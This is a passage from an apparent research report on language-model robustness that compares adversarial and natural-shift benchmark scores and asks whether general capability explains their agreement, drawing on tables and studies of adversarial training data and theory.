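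The apparent lack of progress is partly due to differences in the instructions. GPT-4o scored 50.4% on AdvGLUE's MNLI items, well below the 67.8% that the much weaker ChatGPT scored in 2023. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", while Deniz and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether one sentence entails the other and allowed "yes", "maybe" or "no". A model can easily answer "no" for both neutral and contradictory pairs. Scores from different studies therefore can't be combined into one ranking, even when the test items are identical.

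AdvGLUE++ is harder, perhaps because many of its examples are mislabeled. On its MNLI items, GPT-4o scored 35.8% and Grok 3 scored 27.9%, close to or below the 33% expected from guessing. Many of the automatic attacks generated for the original AdvGLUE changed the meaning of the text or misled human annotators, and its creators had to filter them out. If AdvGLUE++ contains many similar examples, a model that reads the altered text correctly will often be marked wrong.

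The restyled reviews have the same weakness. One original review praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Its romantic-poetry version, "Though laced with humour and fanciful touches, the film's young ladies' view", breaks off before giving a verdict, so the praise is lost. No model can reliably recover a label that the rewriting has removed, so the highest achievable score is probably well below 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, at 91.6%, may already be close to it.

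This makes the shift test the weaker of the two for comparing strong models. In the 2026 results, the top 20 models' scores span 15.6 points on adversarial text and 9.2 on shifted text, and some of that smaller range is noise. Scores on DDXPlus have more room to vary. In 2024, Mixtral's accuracy on it was 37.0% unaided and 60.0% with a version of AHP that the researchers had adapted to shifted text. A test like this, with more than 100 patients and current models, would be more informative about natural shift than another set of restyled film reviews.

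## Does general capability explain the agreement?

General capability probably explains much of the agreement between the two kinds of robustness, but no study has measured how much. In one set of 26 chat models, those that scored higher on ordinary benchmarks also scored higher on the adversarial benchmarks ANLI and AdvGLUE. Other studies found that accuracy on shifted data usually rises with clean accuracy. Nobody appears to have measured capability and both kinds of robustness in the same language models, so connecting these findings requires some arithmetic and an assumption.

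### How one cause can link two tests

A larger model with more training data tends to be better both at recognising "fo01ish" as "foolish" and at understanding a complaint about a kettle. Scores on the two tests would then rise together across models, even if coping with typos and new topics had nothing else in common.

If capability is the only link between two tests, and each score is linearly related to capability, the correlation between the tests is the product of their correlations with capability. Two tests that each correlate at 0.8 with capability would correlate at 0.64 with each other. A higher correlation would mean that something else also links them, and a lower one would mean that something else moves their scores in opposite directions.

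### A capability score for 26 chat models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks sold as safety tests mostly measure general capability. They first gave each model a single capability score:

1. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text).
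2. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models.

If z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, the score is:

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, with w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₂² = 1

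Mixtral 8x22B Instruct had a general capability score of 4.85, Llama-3 8B Instruct 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat −7.56. This score explains 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain about 8%. If every pair correlated at 0.675, the average that Ren and colleagues found, it would explain 70.2% (own calculation).

They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. As a check, they repeated this with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 of 26 models where they could estimate it. The paper reports these correlations as percentages.

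| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| The matching plain GLUE tasks | 0.617 | not given |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients (GCG) | −0.284 | −0.092 |

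A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Each score here is the share of attacks that failed, so a higher score means a safer model.

ANLI correlates with capability more strongly than the 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another on average. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. They call any correlation below 0.40 low, and AdvGLUE++'s correlation with capability is just above that threshold.

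These figures are not precise to three decimal places. Assuming all 26 models took every test, the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for ANLI, 0.3 to 0.8 for AdvGLUE and 0.1 to 0.7 for AdvGLUE++ (own calculation). The intervals for two of the three jailbreak tests include zero.

The comparison with plain GLUE bears most directly on adversarial robustness. AdvGLUE, the edited version, correlates with capability about as strongly as the unedited tasks do. Ren and colleagues conclude that the edits do not meaningfully separate the benchmark from capability.

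That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that GLUE and AdvGLUE rank models alike. Two tests that correlate with capability at 0.617 and 0.655 could still have a correlation with each other as low as −0.19 (own calculation). The correlation between GLUE and AdvGLUE scores for the 26 models would show whether they do, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Refusing is a different outcome from answering correctly

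Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on static adversarial tests correlate with capability, while scores on dynamic tests do not. Their results for language models can't establish this, because the three jailbreak sets are also static. They contain transfer attacks, which were prepared in advance rather than developed against each model separately.

The study's image results make a better comparison. Across 63 image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of unedited photographs chosen because models find them hard, correlated at 0.979 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy under projected gradient descent, which searches for a damaging change to each image, correlated at −0.418 with ordinary accuracy. Both tests count correct labels, so the difference could come from whether a test uses fixed images or searches for damaging changes. However, all 63 classifiers had been trained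 to resist attacks, and differences in how heavily they were trained for this may partly explain the negative correlation. The study has no equivalent experiment on text.

A model succeeds on ANLI and AdvGLUE by giving the right label, but on the jailbreak tests it succeeds by not helping. A model that refused every request would therefore score 100% on the jailbreak tests and zero on ANLI. A model too weak to follow a jailbreak's instructions may also look safe, which could be one reason for the negative correlations.

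Later work supports treating refusal separately. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found separate factors for strictness in refusing and truthfulness, with a correlation of only 0.01. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a test of refusing harmful requests, so it isn't a pure measure of correct answers. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

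The scoring method may also matter. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks scored by a language-model judge ranked models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the free-response refusal tests. ANLI and AdvGLUE ask for one of a few labels, while jailbreak tests use free responses, so format could explain part of the gap between them.

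The negative link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks has not held up in newer models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability by MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation between capability and safety under three jailbreak templates was 0.08 for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 for an expanded set of 41 models, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. After they adjusted for capability, models from different developers still differed considerably in safety, so developers' refusal training seems to matter more than capability.

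The jailbreak results measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it answers correctly under attack, so they can't show that resisting typos or misleading sentences is independent of capability.

### Shifted accuracy usually follows clean accuracy

Ren and colleagues didn't test models on a natural-shift suite, so evidence for the other half of the common-cause account has to come from elsewhere, and the best-known evidence is from images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on clean data against its accuracy on shifted data. The points usually fell close to a straight line when both axes were scaled with the probit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

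For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, clean accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images from later years and different regions, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's size or training it for longer changed both accuracies together, following the same linear trend.

A single line does not fit all models on every task. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. In a wildlife task, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

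These experiments all used images, although Miller and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a similar line for a rebuilt version of the question-answering test SQuAD. GLUE-X gives broader evidence for text. Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between clean and shifted scores on most of its tasks, and a straight line through the averages of their 19 models has an R² of 0.93 (own calculation). Factors unrelated to clean accuracy, including any separate ability to handle new sources, can therefore account for only 7% of the variation in shifted averages.

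Their published scores don't support the one exception they report, an inverse relation on the paraphrase task MRPC. They suggest a small test sample can produce such a result, but the shifted tests for MRPC contain more than 420,000 items.

BOSS shows a less regular picture. Yuan and colleagues changed a model's clean accuracy by varying its size, its training time, the number of training examples and the number of parameters that training could adjust. The relation with shifted accuracy took different shapes:

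| Task | As clean accuracy rises, shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | rises in a straight line |
| Named entity recognition | rises in a straight line |
| Toxicity detection | rises in a straight line on most sets, but falls on AdvCivil |
| Question answering | rises slowly, then quickly |
| Natural language inference | mostly falls, then rises |

Models may learn shortcuts first and the task itself only later. For instance, a half-trained model that relies on words shared by the premise and hypothesis improves on MNLI while getting worse on ANLI, until it learns enough to ignore the shortcut.

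The shapes of the plots vary mostly by task, not by kind of robustness. DynaSent, which is adversarial, follows a straight line like the natural sentiment sets, and AdvQA has the same bend as NewsQA and SearchQA. A common cause would produce this pattern, since both kinds of accuracy change in a similar way as a model gets better at the task. AdvCivil is the clear exception. But many of the points represent small or partly trained versions of the same few models, so the shapes may not describe differences between finished models from different developers.

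### Comparing models at equal clean accuracy

*Effective robustness* measures how far a model lies above or below the usual line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines it with a baseline β, the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a model's clean accuracy. With C for clean accuracy and N for natural-shift accuracy:

E(f) = N(f) − β(C(f))

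To find β, researchers fit a line to a set of reference models that had no special robustness training. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes, they usually put both accuracies on a logit scale first:

logit β(c) = a + b · logit(c), where logit(c) = ln( c / (1 − c) )

Suppose the fit gives a = −1 and b = 1. A model with 90% clean accuracy should then score 76.8% on shifted text, and one with 80% should score 59.5%. If the first model actually scores 80%, its effective robustness is 3.2 points. If both models instead score exactly as predicted, both have zero effective robustness, but the ordinary robustness drop makes the second look worse because it loses 20.5 points and the first loses 13.2.

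A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on clean data while its shifted accuracy stays the same. It therefore helps to also measure *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces. A useful intervention should raise both effective and relative robustness.

The models in GLUE-X differ little in effective robustness. If β is a straight line fitted to the 19 averages, T5-small is furthest above it, at +2.6 points, and ELECTRA-base is furthest below, at −1.7, while the shifted averages span 13.5 points (own calculation). ELECTRA-large and T5-large are both about 1.2 points above the line, although their AdvGLUE scores differ by 15 points.

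*Partial correlation* asks whether two tests still agree once a third measure has been taken into account. For an adversarial test A, a natural-shift test N and a capability score S, it is:

r(A,N given S) = [ r(A,N) − r(A,S) · r(N,S) ] / √( (1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(N,S)²) )

The numerator of the partial correlation is the observed correlation minus the correlation that a common cause alone would produce. For rank correlations, Wang, Han and colleagues remove the effect of capability in an equivalent way. They rank the models on each measure, predict the ranks on the two tests from the capability ranks, and correlate the prediction errors.

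The raw and partial correlations can differ widely. For the invented models A to F, which come in pairs with equal clean accuracy, the shifted and adversarial rankings correlate at 0.83, and each correlates at 0.96 with clean accuracy. The partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is −1, because all the agreement between the two tests comes from clean accuracy.

### How much agreement must a common cause produce?

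Even without testing the same models on everything, one can calculate limits. If two tests both correlate strongly with capability, they can't be unrelated to each other. The lowest possible correlation is the one at which the partial correlation equals −1:

r(A,N) ≥ r(A,S) · r(N,S) − √( (1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(N,S)²) )

A correlation can be pictured as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and one of 0.815 to about 35 degrees. The angle between the two tests can be at most the sum, 61 degrees, so the correlation between them must be at least the cosine of 61 degrees, or 0.48.

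The table applies this to Ren and colleagues' figures, with an assumed correlation of 0.9 between natural-shift accuracy and the capability score in the same 26 models. Nobody has measured that correlation.

| Adversarial test | Lowest possible correlation with natural-shift accuracy | Correlation if capability is the only link | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
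| AdvGLUE++ | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

If the assumption holds, capability alone guarantees a moderate correlation for ANLI, a weak one for AdvGLUE and almost none for AdvGLUE++ (own calculation). The ranges are wide, so the tests could still share something beyond capability, or be negatively correlated once capability is controlled for.

The guarantee may not hold if the correlation between natural-shift accuracy and capability is below 0.9. The lower limit stays above zero only if this correlation exceeds 0.58 for ANLI, 0.76 for AdvGLUE and 0.89 for AdvGLUE++.

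The figure of 0.9 may be too high for a suite like GLUE-X. Its ranking correlates at 0.95 with clean GLUE, but plain GLUE tasks correlate at only 0.617 with the capability score. If both figures held for the same models, GLUE-X would correlate with capability at between 0.34 and 0.83 (own calculation). At the middle of that range, 0.59, the lower limit for ANLI falls to 0.01 and the other two become negative. This is only a rough check, because the 0.95 comes from older fine-tuned models and a slightly different set of tasks, but it shows that tracking clean accuracy on one set of tasks isn't the same as tracking general capability.

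Real scores also show that the limits can't be applied to other models. Among the ten models from early 2023, most of which scored close to chance on ANLI, the correlations between ANLI and the two shifted tests were far below 0.48.

### Is capability something to control for?

Controlling for capability may also remove part of robustness itself. A model might handle a typo by using the rest of the sentence to work out the intended word, and the same skill would help it on unfamiliar text and on ordinary benchmarks. The two kinds of robustness could then share this skill and still show a partial correlation near zero, because the capability score already reflects it.

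Ren and colleagues give informal arguments for and against treating robustness as part of general capability. The argument for is that a model that resists attacks must have learned better representations, and that intelligence consists of generalising to harder cases. The argument against is that robustness concerns rare cases while capability concerns average ones, just as resisting poisons doesn't make a person more intelligent. They want measurements to settle such disputes. But a high correlation between robustness and capability is consistent with robustness being either a part of capability or a separate property that improves alongside it.

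The choice of benchmarks increases the overlap. Two of the 12 benchmarks in the capability score, HellaSwag and Winogrande, were built with adversarial filtering, so the score partly measures success on adversarially selected text.

Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies could remove the main component of all the benchmarks being compared before looking for narrower relations. In a study of robustness, that component would be calculated partly from the robustness tests, so subtracting it would necessarily remove some of the variation those tests share. Ren and colleagues avoid this by calculating capability from a separate group of benchmarks.

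Controlling for general capability can also remove too little of its influence. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that benchmarks usually rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.809, but that GSM8K agreed less well with older tests of knowledge. Its data don't settle whether capability is one dimension or several. If there are several, adversarial and natural-shift tests might still agree after the adjustment because both need some skill that the capability score barely covers. Random error in the score has a similar effect, since adjusting for an imprecise measure removes only part of capability's influence.

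The uncorrected correlation is the right one for choosing between finished models, because a model that is robust through general capability is still robust. A researcher looking for a shared mechanism also needs the partial correlation, and should state what the capability score contains.

### What newer models could settle

Studies from 2026 have repeated parts of Ren and colleagues' analysis on newer models, but not the part about ANLI and AdvGLUE. Desai and colleagues confirmed that several kinds of safety test rank models much as capability tests do, and found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Their 11 categories don't include robustness to edited or shifted text. Wang, Han and colleagues cover jailbreaks and attacks on AI agents, which test whether models avoid harmful actions.

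Small samples also make this question hard to answer. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety tests in their first seven models, but it was 0.02 once they had 18. They estimate that a study of about 20 models would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.62. Having the same chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take about 86 models (own calculation).

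The 2026 edition of aiXamine has adversarial and shift scores for 121 models, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.75. Adding a capability score for each model from benchmarks outside the suite would be enough to calculate the partial correlation, controlling for capability. However, aiXamine's shift test uses restyled film reviews, so a more convincing study would also need ordinary text from new sources.

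## Does training for one kind of robustness improve the other?

Some methods of training for one kind of robustness also improve the other. In question answering, adding training data from varied sources raised accuracy on both shifted and perturbed text. Training on questions written to fool a model helped mainly with other adversarial questions, and helped less with shifted text than training on the same number of ordinary questions. Adversarial training, which perturbs each training example to mislead the model, improved BERT by one or two points on several mild shifts. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for current large language models.

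### Questions written to fool a model

The best evidence on adversarial data comes from an experiment by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that succeeded. The 741 workers wrote over 150,000 questions.

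For BERT, Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each:

- **Ordinary** questions came from the group with no model to fool.
- **Attempted** questions were a random sample of those written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded.
- **Successful** questions were only those that BERT got wrong.

The sets have the same number of questions about each passage, so differences in the results come from the questions, not the topics. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times. They tested the models on the three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI* and on 12 datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition whose sources include news, biomedical papers and school textbooks.

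The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of questions each model answered exactly right, compared with training on ordinary questions. The figures are averages over the test sets (own calculation).

| Fine-tuned model | Attempted: adversarial tests | Attempted: MRQA | Successful: adversarial tests | Successful: MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.7 | −3.0 | −0.8 | −9.8 |
| RoBERTa | +9.3 | −1.3 | +8.5 | −5.9 |
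| ELECTRA | +3.3 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −6.4 |

All three models did worse on MRQA after training on either kind of adversarial question than after training on ordinary ones. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12 datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, it answered 35.1% of questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on successful adversarial ones.

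Only RoBERTa gained much on the three adversarial test sets. Kaushik and colleagues report gains of 6.2, 9.3 and 9.1 points, but these figures match the runs that also trained on 23,100 older questions. With the new questions alone, the gains in their table are 6.3, 10.2 and 9.1 points.

DROP, one of the MRQA datasets, makes the loss on shifted text look smaller than it was. Crowdworkers wrote its questions to defeat a model, and many require arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on DROP after training on ordinary questions and 38.1% after training on attempted ones. Without DROP, RoBERTa's average losses on MRQA grow to 2.6 points for attempted questions and 7.3 for successful ones (own calculation).

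The bonus probably explains part of the loss on the other datasets. Only 50 of the 1,130 successful questions in the development set begin with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. BERT may have been good at finding dates, giving workers a reason to ask about something else. Adversarial filtering can remove items that test a basic skill from a test set, and the training data here may have lost such items too.

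### Worse than ordinary data, but often better than no new data

Whether adversarial questions reduce accuracy depends on what they are compared with. In a second series of runs, Kaushik and colleagues added each new set of questions to the 23,100 older ones from Google's Natural Questions dataset. The table shows the average percentage answered exactly right (own calculation).

| Training data | BERT: adversarial | BERT: MRQA | RoBERTa: adversarial | RoBERTa: MRQA |
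|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions only | 8.9 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| With ordinary questions | 19.1 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| With attempted questions | 23.8 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| With successful questions | 22.7 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Adding attempted questions raised RoBERTa's adversarial score by 10 points but left its MRQA score almost unchanged. BERT improved on both kinds of test with every new set of questions. Adding the successful questions caused the only drop, lowering RoBERTa's MRQA score by 4.4 points.

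For a developer with a fixed budget, ordinary questions are the better training data for shifted text, and questions written to fool the model are better for adversarial text. Keeping only the questions that did fool the model makes little sense for either purpose, because training on all the attempts gave slightly higher scores on adversarial text as well.

The table leaves out ELECTRA because its published scores for these runs look unreliable. In the row for successful questions, 10 of ELECTRA's 12 MRQA scores are identical to BERT's, which suggests a copying error.

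### Would more rounds help?

Kaushik and colleagues collected adversarial questions in a single round, against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that this was too short a test. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), they collected natural language inference examples over 20 rounds, retraining a RoBERTa model after each round so that workers always faced its latest version. One comparison group wrote examples against a model that never changed, and another wrote them without a model. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

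To make 20 rounds affordable, the study used only ten passages, all from old books on Project Gutenberg. For the final test, researchers wrote roughly 980 new sentences about the same passages. They made the sentences difficult, but without trying to fool a model.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on adversarial examples targeting its own updated versions had reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for humans. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which puts the ordinary model at about 79% (own calculation). Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues found them better value in the long run.

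The adversarial data also had fewer of the shortcuts that make inference models brittle. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which isn't enough to do the task properly, predicted the correct label 75.4% of the time on ordinary data and 69.7% on the data from the updated model. The adversarial sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary.

This improvement didn't carry over to data from other sources, HANS and MNLI-mismatched, where the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model they had started from. The gain on the main test therefore reflects better performance on harder sentences about familiar passages, and provides little evidence about robustness to natural shift.

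But the lack of improvement is also weak evidence. The starting model had already learned from MNLI's large training set, so seven thousand examples about ten passages were unlikely to add much. Twenty rounds over thousands of passages might do more, but Wallace and colleagues didn't try this because of the cost.

A cheaper way to get more adversarial data is to have a model write it. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a system that does this in four steps:

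1. Take passages from Wikipedia.
2. Use a model to pick out phrases that could be answers.
3. Use a second model, trained partly on the questions from *Beat the AI*, to write a question for each phrase.
4. Discard or relabel questions whose answers look wrong, based on whether several question-answering models agree.

Adding synthetic data to the training set raised the best score on the *Beat the AI* questions by 3.7 F1 points and improved accuracy on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets. People trying to fool models trained with the synthetic data succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without it.

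This result and Kaushik and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding come from different comparisons. Kaushik and colleagues compared training on adversarial questions with training on the same number of ordinary ones, whereas the comparison here was between training with and without the synthetic questions. When Kaushik and colleagues added attempted questions to existing data, BERT also improved on both kinds of test. The sheer amount of synthetic data may account for much of the improvement on MRQA.

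### Training for shifted text

The reverse question is whether methods meant to help with shifted text also help with adversarial edits. Gokhale and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with four such methods:

- **Extra datasets** for the same task, such as MNLI in addition to SNLI.
- **Augmentation**, which adds automatically edited copies of the training examples.
- **Debiasing**, which discourages the model from relying on known shortcuts.
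- **Filtering**, which uses AFLite to remove the easiest 90% of the training data.

The models were RoBERTa trained on SNLI for natural language inference and BERT trained on Natural Questions for question answering. The perturbed scores are averages over fixed edits to the ordinary test items, such as swapping characters or substituting synonyms.

| Method | Inference: clean | Inference: "shifted" | Inference: perturbed | QA: clean | QA: shifted | QA: perturbed |
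|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | 61.74 | 79.65 | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 |
| Extra datasets | 87.8 | 63.30 | 80.00 | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.14 | 79.97 | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.37 | 80.07 | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.75 | 64.25 | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 |

In question answering, methods that do better on shifted text also tend to do better on perturbed text. The five methods' rankings on the two correlate at ρ = 0.9 (calculated for this report, like the other correlations for this study), with extra datasets first and filtering last on both. However, extra datasets added 9.8 points on shifted text but only 1.4 on perturbed text.

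The pattern seems to differ at inference. The first four methods rank in the same order on both sets of tests (ρ = 1.0), but filtering ranks best on the "shifted" tests and worst on the perturbed ones, so including it lowers the correlation to 0.

That result is weak evidence about natural shift, because all the "shifted" inference tests are challenge sets: a diagnostic set that covers skills such as logic and word knowledge, a set of stress tests, and HANS. Filtering's whole advantage comes from HANS. On the three parts of HANS, the filtered model gained 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while its average on the other seven scores fell slightly, from 68.44 to 68.37. Without HANS, filtering drops from first to last and the correlation between the two rankings rises from 0 to 0.9. But the averages for the five methods are then within 0.3 points of each other, so their order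 may be mostly noise.

Even on the two parts of HANS where the filtered model gained most, it scored only 46.3% and 38.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had become less likely to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, but it still could not reliably tell whether one sentence entailed the other.

Filtering also reduced clean accuracy on natural language inference from 89.6% to 62.6%. The perturbed items are edited SNLI items, so a model that has become much worse at SNLI will do badly on them even if the edits don't affect it. The filtered model scored higher on perturbed text than on clean text. Since edits rarely make a task easier, the two scores may come from different samples of SNLI. If methods are ranked by the share of clean accuracy they keep on perturbed text, filtering moves from last to first, and the correlation with the "shifted" ranking rises from 0 to 0.9.

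Gokhale and colleagues also ran attacks that search for an edit to fool each model, and counted how many attempts this took. The methods' ranking by that count correlates with their shifted scores at 0.7 in question answering and −0.3 in inference. The filtered models were the easiest to fool on both tasks. Together, these results suggest that more varied training data helps with both kinds of robustness, and that discarding most of the data risks reducing both.

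### Why resisting small changes could help with new text

There is also a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with shifted data. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* that a model that resists small perturbations must also do well on any distribution close enough to its training data.

Write ℓ(x) for the model's loss on an input x, and P for the training distribution. The model is robust up to a distance r if the worst small change raises or lowers the loss by at most ε on average:

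E[ max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from P and δ no larger than r

The theorem also uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the examples of one distribution to turn it into another. For the strictest version, W∞, one pairs every example from P with an example from the new distribution Q in the way that makes the largest gap within any pair as small as possible. W∞ is the size of that largest gap.

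The core of the argument takes three steps:

1. If the distance between P and Q is at most r, one can pair each example from Q with an example from P that is no more than r away.
2. Within each pair, the example from Q is just a small perturbation of the example from P. The model's loss on it can exceed the loss on its partner only by as much as a perturbation of size r can cause.
3. Averaging over all pairs gives: average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + ε.

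Suppose perturbations up to size r change the loss by at most 0.05 on average. Then no distribution within distance r can raise the average loss by more than 0.05. A successful defence against attacks therefore also limits how much any nearby shift can raise the average loss.

In practice, a developer has only n training examples and doesn't know P exactly. Yi and colleagues' first theorem therefore requires robustness up to 2r on the training examples, and adds a second term for the error from limited data. With probability at least 1 − θ, the gap between the training loss and the worst loss on any distribution within distance r is at most:

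ε + M √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ) ] / n )

Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of input dimensions and D is the greatest distance between two inputs. A second theorem uses the average squared distance between pairs instead of the largest distance. It tolerates a few distant examples, but it requires the model to resist perturbations up to 2r/ε, which grows as ε shrinks.

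Yi and colleagues then show that adversarial training can produce such a model. At each step, the algorithm searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on a training example and updates the model to reduce the loss on the perturbed version. Under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, the gap between the model's adversarial loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

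### Why a new domain may be too far away

The guarantee covers only nearby distributions. Yi and colleagues say it becomes uninformative when the training and test distributions are far apart, as when a model is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, where most pixels differ.

A new text domain can be just as far away. Turning a film review into a complaint about a kettle greatly changes almost every word vector. Under W∞, the whole new domain is out of range if even a small share of its texts have no close counterpart in the training data.

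Making the model robust over a larger distance wouldn't solve this. "A good film" and "a bad film" differ by one word, so they are closer to each other than either is to a typical kettle review. A radius large enough to reach the kettle reviews would also include edits that reverse the correct label. To label both film reviews correctly, a model must give them different outputs, so ε would have to be large.

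The second term in the bound is also too big to be useful for text. BERT's input can be 128 words or word pieces with 768 numbers each, which makes d = 98,304. Even if the exponent were 1, the lowest value it can approach, the term would exceed the largest possible loss until the model had about 136,000 training examples. With an exponent of 3, the model would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ (own calculation). The theorem gives a reason the two kinds of robustness might be linked, but it can't be used to predict how accurate a particular language model will be on new text.

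### Small gains for BERT on mild shifts

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on text by perturbing BERT's word vectors during fine-tuning. They limited either the total size of the perturbation (ℓ2) or the change to any single number in the vectors (ℓ∞). The table shows accuracy on shifted text, in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
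| SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDb (long film reviews) | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| MNLI telephone calls | MNLI letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| MNLI telephone calls | MNLI face-to-face talk | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |

Adversarial training helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The MNLI results are the most informative, because clean accuracy on telephone calls barely changed (83.01% with ordinary training, 83.16% and 82.90% with adversarial training). The gains on letters and conversations therefore can't come from the model getting better at the original data.

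Results were less consistent on the sentence-similarity task STS-B. Scores, measured as a correlation with human ratings, rose in five of eight comparisons across news headlines, captions and similar sources, and fell in three. The changes ranged from −1.0 to +5.6 points. The published table has no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

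All of these shifts are mild. Both sentiment datasets consist of film reviews, and after adversarial training BERT did slightly better on letters than on the telephone calls it had learned from. The test sets in BOSS are designed to cause large drops in performance, and Yuan and colleagues found that five established robustness methods gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on them. This contrast fits the theory, which guarantees improvement only near the training data, but the two studies also used different models and methods.

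Pretraining may matter more than any special fine-tuning for both kinds of robustness. Yi and colleagues perturbed the inputs of BERT, RoBERTa and a model with random weights, and measured how much their internal representations changed. The representations changed most in the random model, less in BERT, and least in RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data and with more updates than BERT. RoBERTa also tends to do better than BERT on shifted text. This fits the view that general capability improves both kinds of robustness, although three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

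### Image classifiers show both gains and losses

Researchers have studied this question far more thoroughly in image models than in language models, and the results suggest that adversarial training may not help much with natural shifts.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* covers 204 models, 86 of which had some form of robustness training. Among models with non-standard training, robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The only approach that helped across several natural shifts was training on much larger and more varied datasets, and it didn't always work.

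Two exceptions are worth knowing about:

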